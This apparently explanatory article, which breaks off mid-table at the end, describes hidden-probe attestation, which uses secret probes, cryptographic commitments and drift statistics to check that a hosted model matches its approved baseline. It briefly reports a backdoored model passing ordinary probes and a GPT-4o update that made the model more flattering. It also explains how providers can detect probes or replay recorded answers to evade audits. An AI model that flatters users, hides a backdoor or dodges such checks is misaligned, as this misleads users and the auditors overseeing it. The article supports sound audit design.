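# Hidden-probe attestation: checking a deployed model against a committed baseline with secret test inputs

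## What the verifier wants to know, and how the check works

Hidden-probe attestation checks whether a deployed AI model still behaves like the approved version. An auditor asks the approved model a set of secret questions, records its answers, and publishes a short value that prevents anyone from altering the record afterwards. Later, the auditor puts the same questions to the live system. If too many answers differ, the auditor concludes that the system has changed. The name describes a class of schemes rather than a single standard protocol. These schemes borrow from model fingerprinting, the monitoring of commercial AI services, and cryptography.

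Most people who use a large language model never have a copy of it. A company, here called the provider, runs the model on its own servers, and customers send questions and receive answers through an interface (an API). For example, a hospital might use a hosted model for triage. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, and the model rates how urgently the patient needs care. An auditor, here called the verifier, evaluates and approves the model in January. In June, the verifier wants to know whether the provider is still running the same model, but can examine only the model's answers.

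Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) formalize this question in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security in hosted AI. Let M* be the model that the customer contracted for and S whatever actually serves the requests. For every input x that users might send, the distance D(S(x), M*(x)) between the two distributions of answers should be no larger than a small tolerance ε. Without this tolerance, honest providers would fail the check, because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware or when the server processes a request alongside different ones. The verifier cannot try every x, so it tests a sample. When the model is private, the verifier has no copy of M* to run, so it needs a record of M*'s past answers.

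### What can change while the name stays the same

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set during training. A logprob is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. Logprobs can reveal small changes to the model that don't alter its text, but many commercial interfaces return only text, as Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough*.

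A provider can deliberately alter the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, selected set of examples. It can also quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits (4 instead of 16, say), which saves memory and money but changes some of the answers. It can replace the model with a cheaper or older one, or install a backdoor, a behavior that stays dormant until the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are hard to detect with any check based on questions and answers. *Trust from afar* tested altered versions of the small model GPT-2 and found that one backdoored version passed every ordinary set of questions, but a single question written with the trigger in mind exposed it.

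Other changes, some of them bugs, don't affect the weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the other parts of a hosted system: the system prompt (standing instructions the provider places before the user's question), document retrieval, misuse filters, the settings for choosing tokens, the serving software and the hardware. Providers update these layers on their own schedules, usually under the same public name.

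Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is a provider's own account of such a case. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Two other bugs overlapped with this one. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. Users complained throughout August, but their complaints looked like normal variation, and the company's own evaluations did not detect the problem.

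At the 0.8% stage, fewer than two of an audit's 200 secret questions would have gone to the wrong servers on average, and a misrouted question does not always get a different answer. At 16%, the average would have been 32, giving the auditor a far better chance of detecting a problem. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw none, and an auditor could have been in either group.

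A verifier can also miss changes to the product built around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in its coding product: a lower default reasoning level, a caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a new system prompt instruction to give shorter answers. In one later evaluation, that instruction alone lowered performance by 3%. The API was unaffected, so a verifier that sent its questions through the API would have found nothing wrong. It would have had to test the coding product itself.

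Some providers attach labels to their answers that are supposed to help with this. OpenAI's interface has returned a field named system_fingerprint, and the company has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system behind the interface has changed. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values of the field across six model names, using the same prompt and settings every time. Even the most stable name, a dated snapshot that is supposed to stay fixed, returned 37 different values, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field depends on, so a new value doesn't necessarily mean that the model's behavior has changed. The values also vary too much for an auditor to re-examine the model every time a new one appears.

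### Why a published hash and a public test fall short

For ordinary software, an auditor can address this problem by computing a hash of the program file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone with a copy of the file can recompute the hash and compare the two. The provider of the triage model could similarly publish a hash of the model's weights.

The hospital has no copy of the weights and cannot see which weights the server has loaded, so a provider could publish the hash of the approved model and run another one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) raises the same concern about an insurance company that passes an audit and might then switch to an uncertified model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells verifiable AI hosting, says its product adds two things to a public commitment to the weights. One is a mechanism that binds the commitment to the running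 server, and the other is a check that the customer's software performs. Without these additions, a hash identifies a weights file but doesn't show whether the server is running it.

So the verifier has to look at behavior. If it runs a published test on the live system every month, the provider can prepare for the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. A provider can also gain this advantage without bad intent, since published questions easily end up in training data.

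*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a less innocent example, citing a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the advertisements on the company's platforms. According to the report, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This made the regulators' search results look cleaner, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

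A provider that knows the questions may need to change very few answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues consider a fairness audit of 400 decisions, split evenly between two groups, in which the auditor compares the groups' approval rates. Changing one decision moves one group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so a provider that exceeds the permitted gap by 0.01 can pass by changing two decisions. A check for drift is somewhat harder to cheat, because the provider has to restore most of the answers that moved. But if it knows the questions, it can store the approved model's answers and replay them.

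### Two secrets

The provider keeps the weights secret from the verifier because they are its most valuable asset and a leaked copy cannot be recalled. The verifier keeps its probes, the inputs whose answers it will compare with those on record, secret from the provider. Keeping both secrets makes the check harder because the verifier needs answers from a model it is not allowed to hold, and the model runs on machines whose owner should not learn which inputs are probes. *Cove*, a system for confidential audits, starts from the same situation, in which developers and auditors hold weights, code and evaluation data that they cannot show one another. Three tools from cryptography and hardware security are relevant to this problem.

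A commitment scheme takes a message m and fresh randomness ρ and produces a short value, com = Commit(m; ρ), which its owner publishes. The owner can later open the commitment by revealing m and ρ, and anyone can check that they produce the same value. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that com leaks nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages. The provider can commit to weights that it never reveals, and the verifier can commit to probes and recorded answers that it will reveal later or only in part.

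A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. A provider could use one to prove that an answer came from the weights in that commitment, and therefore from the approved model, without handing over the model.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) serves a similar purpose using hardware. The chip records what software runs on it and restricts what that software can do, and an outsider can get verifiable information from the chip instead of trusting the company that operates it (MIRI, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) audited the Llama-3.1 model inside such environments, aiming to protect sensitive data even when the provider and auditor do not trust each other.

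The main reason to use probes instead of these tools is that anyone with an account can send probes without the provider's agreement. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defenses for hosted AI and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware ones without the provider's help.

### The check in six steps

Suppose the verifier in the hospital example holds a probe bank of 2,400 short patient descriptions and uses 200 of them each month, which is enough for a year without repeats. Numerical noise makes 1% of an unchanged model's answers differ from the record, compared with 7% for a modified model. These figures are illustrative.

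1. The provider commits to the model. At the time of approval it publishes a commitment to the weights and to the settings around them, such as the system prompt.
2. The verifier draws the probes. It assembles the bank in private and picks at random which 200 probes each month's audit will use.
3. The verifier records the approved model's answers to the whole bank and publishes a commitment to the probes and the answers. The approved model and its recorded answers together form the baseline. If the provider's own machines produce these answers, the verifier needs some way to keep the provider from reading or saving the probes.
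4. The verifier queries the deployed system. Each month it sends that month's 200 probes, ideally in a form that looks like any other request from a hospital.
5. The verifier measures the drift. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of probes whose answer differs from the recorded one. An unchanged model should produce about 2 flips in 200 and the modified one about 14. Chance moves both numbers, so the verifier fixes a threshold in advance, calculated from the rate of false alarms that it can accept.
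6. The verifier publishes a verdict. It can also open its commitment for the probes it has just used, so that outsiders can confirm that the recorded answers are older than the audit. The provider can then read those probes too, and the verifier should not count on them again.

Researchers have built and tested much of the middle of this sequence. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) check whether a reseller passes requests on to the model it advertises. They generate obscure factual questions with numerical answers, keep those that the genuine model answers consistently, and ask it those questions again to measure how often its answers change. Then they ask the reseller the same questions and apply a statistical test to the number of mismatches. Across 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller, and it raised no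 false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. A verdict of "same" means only that the audit did not find enough mismatches to rule out ordinary noise.

Bruckner's protocol is similar but uses much smaller probes. The verifier repeatedly asks for, say, a random number between 1 and 100 and compares the pattern of answers with one recorded from a trusted source. With the full set of questions, its equal error rate, where it wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts impostors, is 7.3%. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. It records how an agent behaves with a known model as a fixed reference and repeats the test from time to time. The paper describes its results as behavioral evidence about which model is answering, not as attestation of the weights.

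These three procedures compare behavior and involve no cryptographic commitment to the model. *Trust from afar* comes closest to combining the two. It proposes sending each response with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from a committed model. The full six-step check therefore combines separate parts, and good results for one part do not necessarily hold for the whole check.

In the work on KBF, four genuine models reproduced their own recorded answers only 84% to 93% of the time on the questions that Fang and colleagues found most informative. A flip rate of 7%, which signals a modified model in the hospital example, would be normal for even the most consistent of these four. The method still works because other models reproduced the recorded answers only 44% to 79% of the time. Before interpreting a flip rate, the verifier therefore has to run its own probes on the genuine model and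 measure how often the answers change.

### Careless, cost-cutting and adversarial providers

How much the verifier can conclude from a passed audit depends on what the provider was trying to do. A careless provider changes the system without meaning to deceive anyone. The label is a little unfair, since it covers routine maintenance and staged rollouts as well as bugs. Ristea and Mavroudis treat this as the baseline case. One of their examples is GPT-4o, which became noticeably more flattering after an update in April 2025. OpenAI rolled the update back within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. A careless provider does not look for probes, so the verifier only has to ask enough questions of the right kind.

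A cost-cutting provider sells one model and serves something cheaper. Evidence suggests that customers often do not get exactly the model they were sold. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of companies hosting Meta's Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Neither result proves intent, because a compressed model and a misconfigured server can look much the same from outside. Bruckner classifies dishonest providers by how much effort they make, and his first two types are cost-cutters of this kind. The first swaps the model without inspecting the traffic. The second recognizes well-known audit questions and forwards them to the genuine model, which defeats a published test but does little against new questions that look ordinary.

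An adversarial provider studies the audit and may tune the changed model until it reproduces the old answers on the questions it expects. *ProbeID* (2026) analyzes this kind of attacker, though for the software tools that AI agents call, not for models. Before the verifier draws any probes, the attacker chooses a set of inputs on which it will behave correctly, and it drifts on all others. If that set covers a fraction ρ of the questions the verifier might ask, the chance that m independent probes all fall inside it is ρ^m. Even if the attacker has prepared for 98% of possible questions, the chance that 200 probes all fall inside its set is only about 1.8%. This calculation assumes that the attacker chooses the set without knowing the probes, and *ProbeID* explicitly excludes an attacker that sees the probes before it responds.

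Bruckner argues that imitation is not much of a threat, since a provider that could match the approved model on arbitrary questions would in effect be running that model. That seems right for a provider that has to treat all its traffic alike. But a provider that can pick out the verifier's requests doesn't need to imitate the approved model, because it can keep a copy and use it for those requests alone. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore see probing as a way to detect unintended change, but doubt that it can prove a model's identity against a provider determined to hide it.

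## Committing to the baseline

In the hospital example, the provider and the verifier each put something on record in January and rely on it in June. By then, a provider that has switched to a cheaper model could claim that the verifier approved that model in January, and a verifier that wants to find fault could pick the probes that make the provider look worst. If both publish commitments in January, neither can change its record unnoticed.

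### What each side fixes in advance

The provider commits to the weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for auditing hosted language models, has the provider publish a hash of the full-precision model it says it serves at deployment. Quantizing the weights changes the hash even though it may barely change the answers, so the two sides have to agree on which version of the file is approved.

A model's answers depend on more than its weights, so *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) binds an approval to a hash of the whole configuration, which covers the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. Changing any of these voids the approval, so even an authorized update needs a new baseline.

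A provider that commits to its weights with a plain hash would have to hand over the whole file to open the commitment directly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) instead uses a vector commitment, which fixes a long list of values and lets the provider reveal single entries.

The verifier commits to the probes and the recorded answers. Without this commitment, it could make an honest provider fail the check. In the hospital example, an unchanged model gives a different answer to about 1% of probes, or 24 of the 2,400 in the bank. A verifier could run all 2,400 on the live system, then report on a set of 200 that includes all 24 flips. The flip rate would be 12%, well above the 7% that signals a modified model.

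Committing to the bank doesn't prevent this, because all 24 probes are in the bank. The verifier also has to commit to which probes each audit will use. It can commit to a random seed, a number from which a program derives every month's selection. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) uses a seed of at least 256 bits in a similar way, for random noise that protects privacy. Publishing a hash of the seed beforehand prevents anyone from choosing convenient noise later.

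The auditor in deVadoss's scheme samples real user requests instead of sending test questions, and it commits to its selection. Before the first request arrives, it publishes com = Commit(I, r), where I is the random set of requests it will examine and r is fresh randomness. It reveals I and r with its results. The commitment is binding, so the auditor cannot swap cases after seeing how they turned out, and hiding, so the system cannot tell which requests will be examined.

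Finally, both sides need to fix the distance measure and the threshold before the audit. Suppose the June audit finds 8 flips in 200. A limit of 6 would fail the provider and a limit of 10 would pass it. Both limits are defensible when an unchanged model averages 2 flips and the modified one 14, so whoever sets the limit in June decides the result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of models shrunk to run more cheaply, shows how to avoid this. It fixed one of its decision rules before the first compressed model existed and recorded a hash of the table of claims it was going to judge. The rule doesn't have to be secret, so the verifier can publish it with a date, but a provider that knows the limit can try to stay just below it.

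### From a probe to a published root

Suppose that the first probe in the bank reads "Woman, 67, chest pain for two hours" and that the approved model rated it "urgency 2". The verifier generates a random string called a salt, s₁, and computes

h₁ = H(1, s₁, probe₁, answer₁),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes long. It does the same for each of the other pairs, with a new salt every time. It has to write the four fields in a fixed, unambiguous format. Otherwise someone could move the boundary between the probe and the answer and present the same string as a different pair.

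A Merkle tree lets the verifier publish one hash instead of 2,400. The verifier hashes these values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing one letter of one recorded answer would change the root. If the verifier first adds dummy entries to reach a total of 4,096, or 2¹², the tree has 12 levels above the entries.

Next, the verifier publishes the root to fix its date. A root that only the verifier has stored is weak evidence of when it was made, because the verifier could have computed it in June. The verifier can send the root to the provider and to an independent public log on the same day, so that each records when it arrived. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a design for monitoring data centers. In that design, both sides receive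 each hash at practically the same time, so neither has to trust the other's clock.

If the provider disputes a recorded answer in June, the verifier opens that one pair by revealing the probe, the answer, the salt and the 12 neighboring hashes (384 bytes) on the way up the tree. Anyone can then recompute h₁, combine it with the neighbors level by level and compare the result with the published root. The contents of the other pairs stay hidden. *MemMark* (2026), which keeps tamper-evident records of what AI agents store in memory, also uses Merkle trees, so that someone who has lost part of the log can still check a surviving entry against the signed root.

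SD-JWT, a digital credential format from the internet standards body IETF, uses salted hashes. In one of its examples, a person shows the region and country in their address without revealing the street. The issuer also adds decoy hashes so that nobody can count the hidden fields. The dummy entries in the verifier's tree can likewise hide the size of the probe bank.

The provider can also build the tree instead. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider records features of the model's internal activity while the model generates an answer, then publishes the tree's 32-byte root along with the text. The verifier then picks random positions for the provider to open.

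Opening a pair proves that the verifier had written down that answer by January, but not that the model gave it. A careless or dishonest verifier could have recorded "urgency 4" in place of "urgency 2", and the tree would preserve the error. The commitment to the weights can help settle such a dispute. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge in which the provider must produce a zero-knowledge proof that a model with the published weight hash gives a particular answer to a particular input, within a tolerance for rounding. The provider could use such a proof to show that its committed model gives "urgency 2". This works best when the settings leave little to chance, because a model that samples its words at random can give both answers. As a precaution that takes less computation, the provider can sign its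 answers in January so that the verifier can include the signatures in the tree.

### Why every pair needs its own salt

A hash function is public, so anyone who guesses the input can confirm the guess by hashing it. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a hashed age. If the age must lie between 18 and 100, an attacker can compute all 83 hashes and see which one matches.

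Short medical prompts are not much safer. Suppose the verifier writes its probes from a template with 83 possible ages, two sexes, 500 symptoms and 20 durations. That makes 1.66 million possible probes, or 8.3 million probe-answer pairs if the model answers with one of five urgency ratings. A computer that calculates a million hashes per second could hash every pair in under nine seconds.

Even without knowing the template, the provider could hash each incoming request together with the approved model's answer and look for a match among the hashes it has seen. A match would identify the request as a probe before the provider had to reply. Publishing only the root makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because whenever the verifier opens a pair, it also reveals the hash of the neighboring entry.

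A secret salt defeats both attacks. A provider that guessed the probe and the answer correctly would still have to find the salt, and a random 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. OpenWallet Foundation Labs gives 128 bits as the minimum and requires a new salt for every item. If all pairs shared one salt, the verifier would reveal it when opening the first pair, and the provider could then guess the others as if they were unsalted.

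Secret salts don't work when outsiders need to check answers against published hashes. *Hashmarks* (2023), for example, proposes publishing the answers to sensitive benchmark questions in hashed form so that others can check their own answers. Anyone who can check an answer can also check a guess, so the proposal relies on deliberately slow hash functions, which make large numbers of guesses require a lot of computation. The verifier in a hidden-probe audit can keep its salts secret until it opens a pair, because outsiders don't need to test answers before then.

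### The model has to come first

Good commitments can still fail if the two sides make them in the wrong order. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* studies audits in which a provider commits to a private model, then proves in zero knowledge that the model does well on the auditor's data. If the provider sees the data before it commits, it can train a model that does well on those examples and badly elsewhere. The commitment then binds the provider to the bad model, and the proof of its good score is still valid. In one experiment, a model certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

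The researchers ran their main experiments on decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, using six standard datasets and audit sets of 500 or 1,000 records. They also report preliminary evidence that the attack works on neural networks. The figures may not carry over to a large language model, but the underlying problem, that the provider knows the test before it settles on a model, is not specific to decision trees. The attack worked even when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data, and common statistical tests did not flag the training data as unusual. Six of the nine published certification schemes the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable. Several of these allow audits on public datasets, which a provider can study in advance.

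A provider can also defeat a drift check if it knows the probes before it submits a model for approval. In December, it can prepare two models that agree on every probe but differ elsewhere. It can then submit one for approval in January and serve the other in June, passing with no more flips than an unchanged model.

If the verifier draws the probes after the provider has committed, the provider can't replay recorded answers unless it learns the probes. An audit that certifies accuracy only once can reveal its data as soon as the provider has committed, but a verifier that wants to reuse its probes in later checks has to keep them hidden.

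*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* proposes a protocol called commit-sample-prove for the one-time audit. The provider first sends com, a commitment to its model. The auditor waits for com before drawing n independent samples from the distribution it cares about and sending them to the provider. The provider answers with a zero-knowledge proof that the model passes the test on those samples and that com is a commitment to that same model.

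To see what the protocol guarantees, suppose the auditor wants the model's true error rate, over all inputs of the relevant kind, to be at most t. It can only observe the error rate on its samples, so it adds a margin δ for bad luck and accepts any model whose observed rate is at most t + δ. The protocol then has two properties:

- Completeness protects honest providers. If the true error rate is at most t, the provider passes except with a small probability.
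- Soundness protects the auditor. If the true error rate of the committed model is above t + 2δ, the provider fails except with a small probability, even if it cheats.

For this accuracy test, the chance of an unlucky sample is at most 2e^(−2nδ²) in both cases. The soundness error also includes the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. With 10,000 samples and a margin of 0.02, the bound is about 0.0007. If t is 5%, a model with a true error rate of 5% or less almost always passes, and a model above 9% almost always fails. The protocol doesn't guarantee either result for models in between. Halving the margin to 0.01 requires 40,000 samples for the same bound.

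The formula assumes that the samples don't influence the choice of model, so the provider has to choose the model before seeing them. A random sample is unlikely to be badly misleading about a model that is already fixed, but the bound doesn't apply if the provider chooses the model after seeing the sample.

For this kind of certification, 200 probes are too few. The same formula would require a margin of about 14 percentage points to keep each error probability at 0.001. For a drift check, 200 are enough because it is easier to detect whether a flip rate that should be near 1% has risen to something like 7%.

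However many samples the auditor draws, the guarantee covers only the distribution they came from, so a hospital whose patients differ from those in the audit gains little from it. The provider also sees the samples during the audit, so the next audit needs fresh ones unless the auditor hides them with additional cryptography or audits real user traffic.

One of the nine schemes, which Kang and colleagues proposed in 2022, already uses a safe order and binds both sides. The provider commits to its model, the client commits to a test set, and both pay a deposit. The client then reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot prove the accuracy it claimed.

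### zkLLMPoT, a version for language models

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to language models. First, the auditor chooses a score and the range of values it will accept. The default score is the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token in a text. The company that trained the model then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the text sequences for the test only after this commitment. The company computes the score, proves that the committed weights produce it, and passes if the proof is valid and the score falls within the range.

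The commitment to the weights includes randomness for the same reason that the probe hashes need salts. After rounding, each weight has only a limited number of likely values. Without the randomness, an auditor could guess the values in a row of weights and check the guess by recomputing the row's commitment.

Liang and colleagues estimated costs for 14 model configurations from four families (OPT, Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder), with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. All estimates are for a 512-token test sequence.

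| Model size | Commitment, once per model | Proof, once per audit | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 138–206 seconds | 41–59 seconds | under half a second |
| 13 billion parameters | about half an hour | 131 seconds | under half a second |

For the smaller models in the table, each proof is about 17 to 20 MiB. Proving time grows much more slowly than model size; a model with 104 times as many parameters took 8.3 times as long. Generating a separate proof for each of 200 probes would still take two to three and a half hours on one of these smaller models, if every probe filled a 512-token sequence.

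The researchers estimated these times by measuring the main operations of a language model separately, on artificial data with the right dimensions, and adding up the results, rather than by timing complete audits. They ran the measurements on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor that nobody else was using, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when others shared it. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers. This copy's score can differ slightly from the deployed model's, so the accepted range has to allow for the difference.

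For the four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues calculate a security level of about 127 bits. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a cheating company therefore has a roughly 1 in 10³⁸ chance of getting a false score accepted. This figure doesn't cover the risk that the auditor happens to choose sequences the model handles unusually well, in which case the proof would be valid but the true score would be misleading.

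### What a commitment doesn't show

A provider can commit to a bad model as easily as to a good one. If the triage model underrated stroke symptoms in January, the verifier's record contains those ratings, and a model that makes the same mistakes in June will pass without a single flip. The verifier therefore has to decide whether the model is good enough to approve before it records the baseline. Proving a score, as zkLLMPoT does, helps only with the property that the auditor chose to score, and Liang and colleagues caution against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

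Like a plain hash, a commitment doesn't show which model is answering the hospital's questions. South and colleagues consider a proof tied to a weight hash enough to confirm a published result. For a model in use, they say the provider would also have to prove that each answer came from weights with the same hash. To reduce the number of proofs, they suggest that users challenge only some answers, either at random or when one looks suspicious. Each proof then covers only the challenged answer.

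## Measuring output drift and setting the threshold

In June, the verifier has the recorded answers and the new answers to the same 200 probes. It needs a measure of how much the answers have changed and a limit above which the model fails. The right measure depends on what the interface returns. Some interfaces return only a label, such as "urgency 2", others return free text, and a minority also return logprobs. More detailed output can reveal smaller changes, but it also shows more of the harmless variation in an unchanged model.

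### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step a language model gives every possible next token i a raw score zᵢ, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

When the temperature setting, T, is 1, the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favor more likely tokens, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most likely one. If the triage model rates a patient "urgency 2" with probability 70% and "urgency 3" with probability 30%, two runs of the same model at T = 1 disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The verifier can avoid this by requesting T = 0, if the interface allows it.

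The rest of the variation comes from arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because it rounds away each 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change how the calculation runs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that most serving software gives identical results for identical batches, but a customer can't control the other requests in a batch. Successive requests may also reach different graphics processors. When the researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the logprob of each token fluctuated around an average.

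Such small errors rarely change a label. If "urgency 2" has a probability of 95%, it remains the most likely label, but if it has 50.1% and "urgency 3" has 49.9%, rounding can reverse their order. At T = 0, an unchanged model therefore gives the same answer every time on most probes, though its answers to a few vary between runs. Long answers vary more, because one different token can change everything the model writes after it.

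### Labels: the flip rate

If aᵢ is the recorded answer to probe i and bᵢ is the new one, the flip rate over n probes is

F = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{bᵢ ≠ aᵢ},

where 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If 5 of 200 answers differ, F is 2.5%.

The verifier should record the model's usual answer to each probe. Suppose the model gives an unusual answer to some probe 10% of the time. If the verifier records a single run in January, the June answer will differ from it 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If it runs the probe several times and records the most common answer, the June answer will differ 10% of the time.

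The verifier also has to compare answers probe by probe. If one patient's rating changes from "urgency 2" to "urgency 3" and another's changes the opposite way, the count of each rating stays the same. An early design of *servseal*, a small open-source tool for checking a served model against a recorded reference, had a similar problem. It pooled the evidence from all probe positions and had a detection power of only 3%.

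Counting flips gives a change from 2 to 3 the same weight as a change from 1 to 5, so for ordered ratings the verifier may also want the average size of the change. Neither measure can detect a change to the model that leaves every label the same.

### Text: maximum mean discrepancy

For free text, the flip rate is of little use because an unchanged model can phrase the same advice in many ways. The verifier can instead collect several answers to each probe in January and again in June, then compare the two collections. A common measure for this is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. For a single probe,

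MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E means the average, y and y′ are two independent January answers, and z and z′ are two independent June answers. (Some authors call the square root of this quantity the MMD.) If the two sets of answers come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If June answers resemble one another more than they resemble January's, it is positive.

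The simplest kernel scores a pair of answers 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between answer frequencies. If "urgency 2" falls from 70% of answers to 50% and "urgency 3" rises from 30% to 50%, the MMD is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this kernel to compare how often AI agents choose particular tools.

Longer answers rarely match exactly, so a small sample may contain no matches, even for an unchanged model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) instead use a kernel based on Hamming distance, which measures similarity by counting the positions where two texts have the same token. For example, if each word is a token, "chest pain needs urgent care" and "chest pain requires urgent care" match in four of five positions, so their similarity is 0.8. If the model always wrote the first sentence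 in January and always writes the second in June, the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. A June sentence with no matching positions would give 2. The exact-match kernel would give 2 in both cases.

The Hamming kernel also misses changes in how words are paired, because it compares each position separately. Suppose half of the January answers are "urgent, ambulance" and half are "routine, clinic", but in June half are "urgent, clinic" and half are "routine, ambulance". Each word appears in each position as often as before, so the MMD is zero, even though the model now sends urgent patients to the clinic.

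The verifier estimates the MMD from a limited number of answers, so the estimate will rarely be exactly zero. A permutation test shows whether it is large enough to matter. The verifier mixes the January and June answers to each probe, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates the MMD. It repeats this many times. If the model has not changed, the real split should look much like the random ones. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the real one. Failing the model when this share is below 5% gives a false alarm rate of about 5%.

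Gao and colleagues tried this test on five Llama and Mistral models. Each trial used 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, with an average of ten continuations per extract, each up to 50 tokens long. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the median detection power was 77.4% across three lower-precision versions and one watermarked version, whose text carried a hidden statistical pattern. The test was much weaker when the only difference was storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32.

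It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia extracts. A verifier may therefore notice a change without guessing which subject the provider trained the model on.

The same researchers ran the survey mentioned earlier, which flagged 11 of 31 Llama endpoints. They compared nine companies' services with the weights Meta had published, at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed them all. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from Meta's version of Llama-3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results date from the summer of 2024 and are not evidence of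 what these companies serve today.

### One answer per probe

Asking the same question ten times costs money and can attract attention. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the live service. The auditor also generates many answers per prompt (100 in the experiments) on its own copy of the genuine model.

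Each answer gets a score based on how the genuine model would have ranked its tokens. The most likely token has rank 1, the next most likely has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score.

The auditor then ranks the live answer's score among those of the 100 reference answers. If it scores higher than 62 of them and ties with 4, its position is a random number between 0.62 and 0.66. For an unchanged model, these positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the live model tends to choose less likely tokens, the positions cluster near 1.

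The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are. With the n positions sorted from smallest (r₁) to largest (rₙ), it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

ω² is about 0.02 for four prompts with positions 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.38 for four with positions 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A real audit would use far more prompts; Zhu and colleagues used 100.

The experiment used prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and simulated a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model. It measured detection power at a 5% false alarm rate for each share of substituted requests, from none to all, then averaged the results over the whole range. A test that never does better than its false alarm rate would score about 0.05.

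| Substitute model | Rank-based test | MMD |
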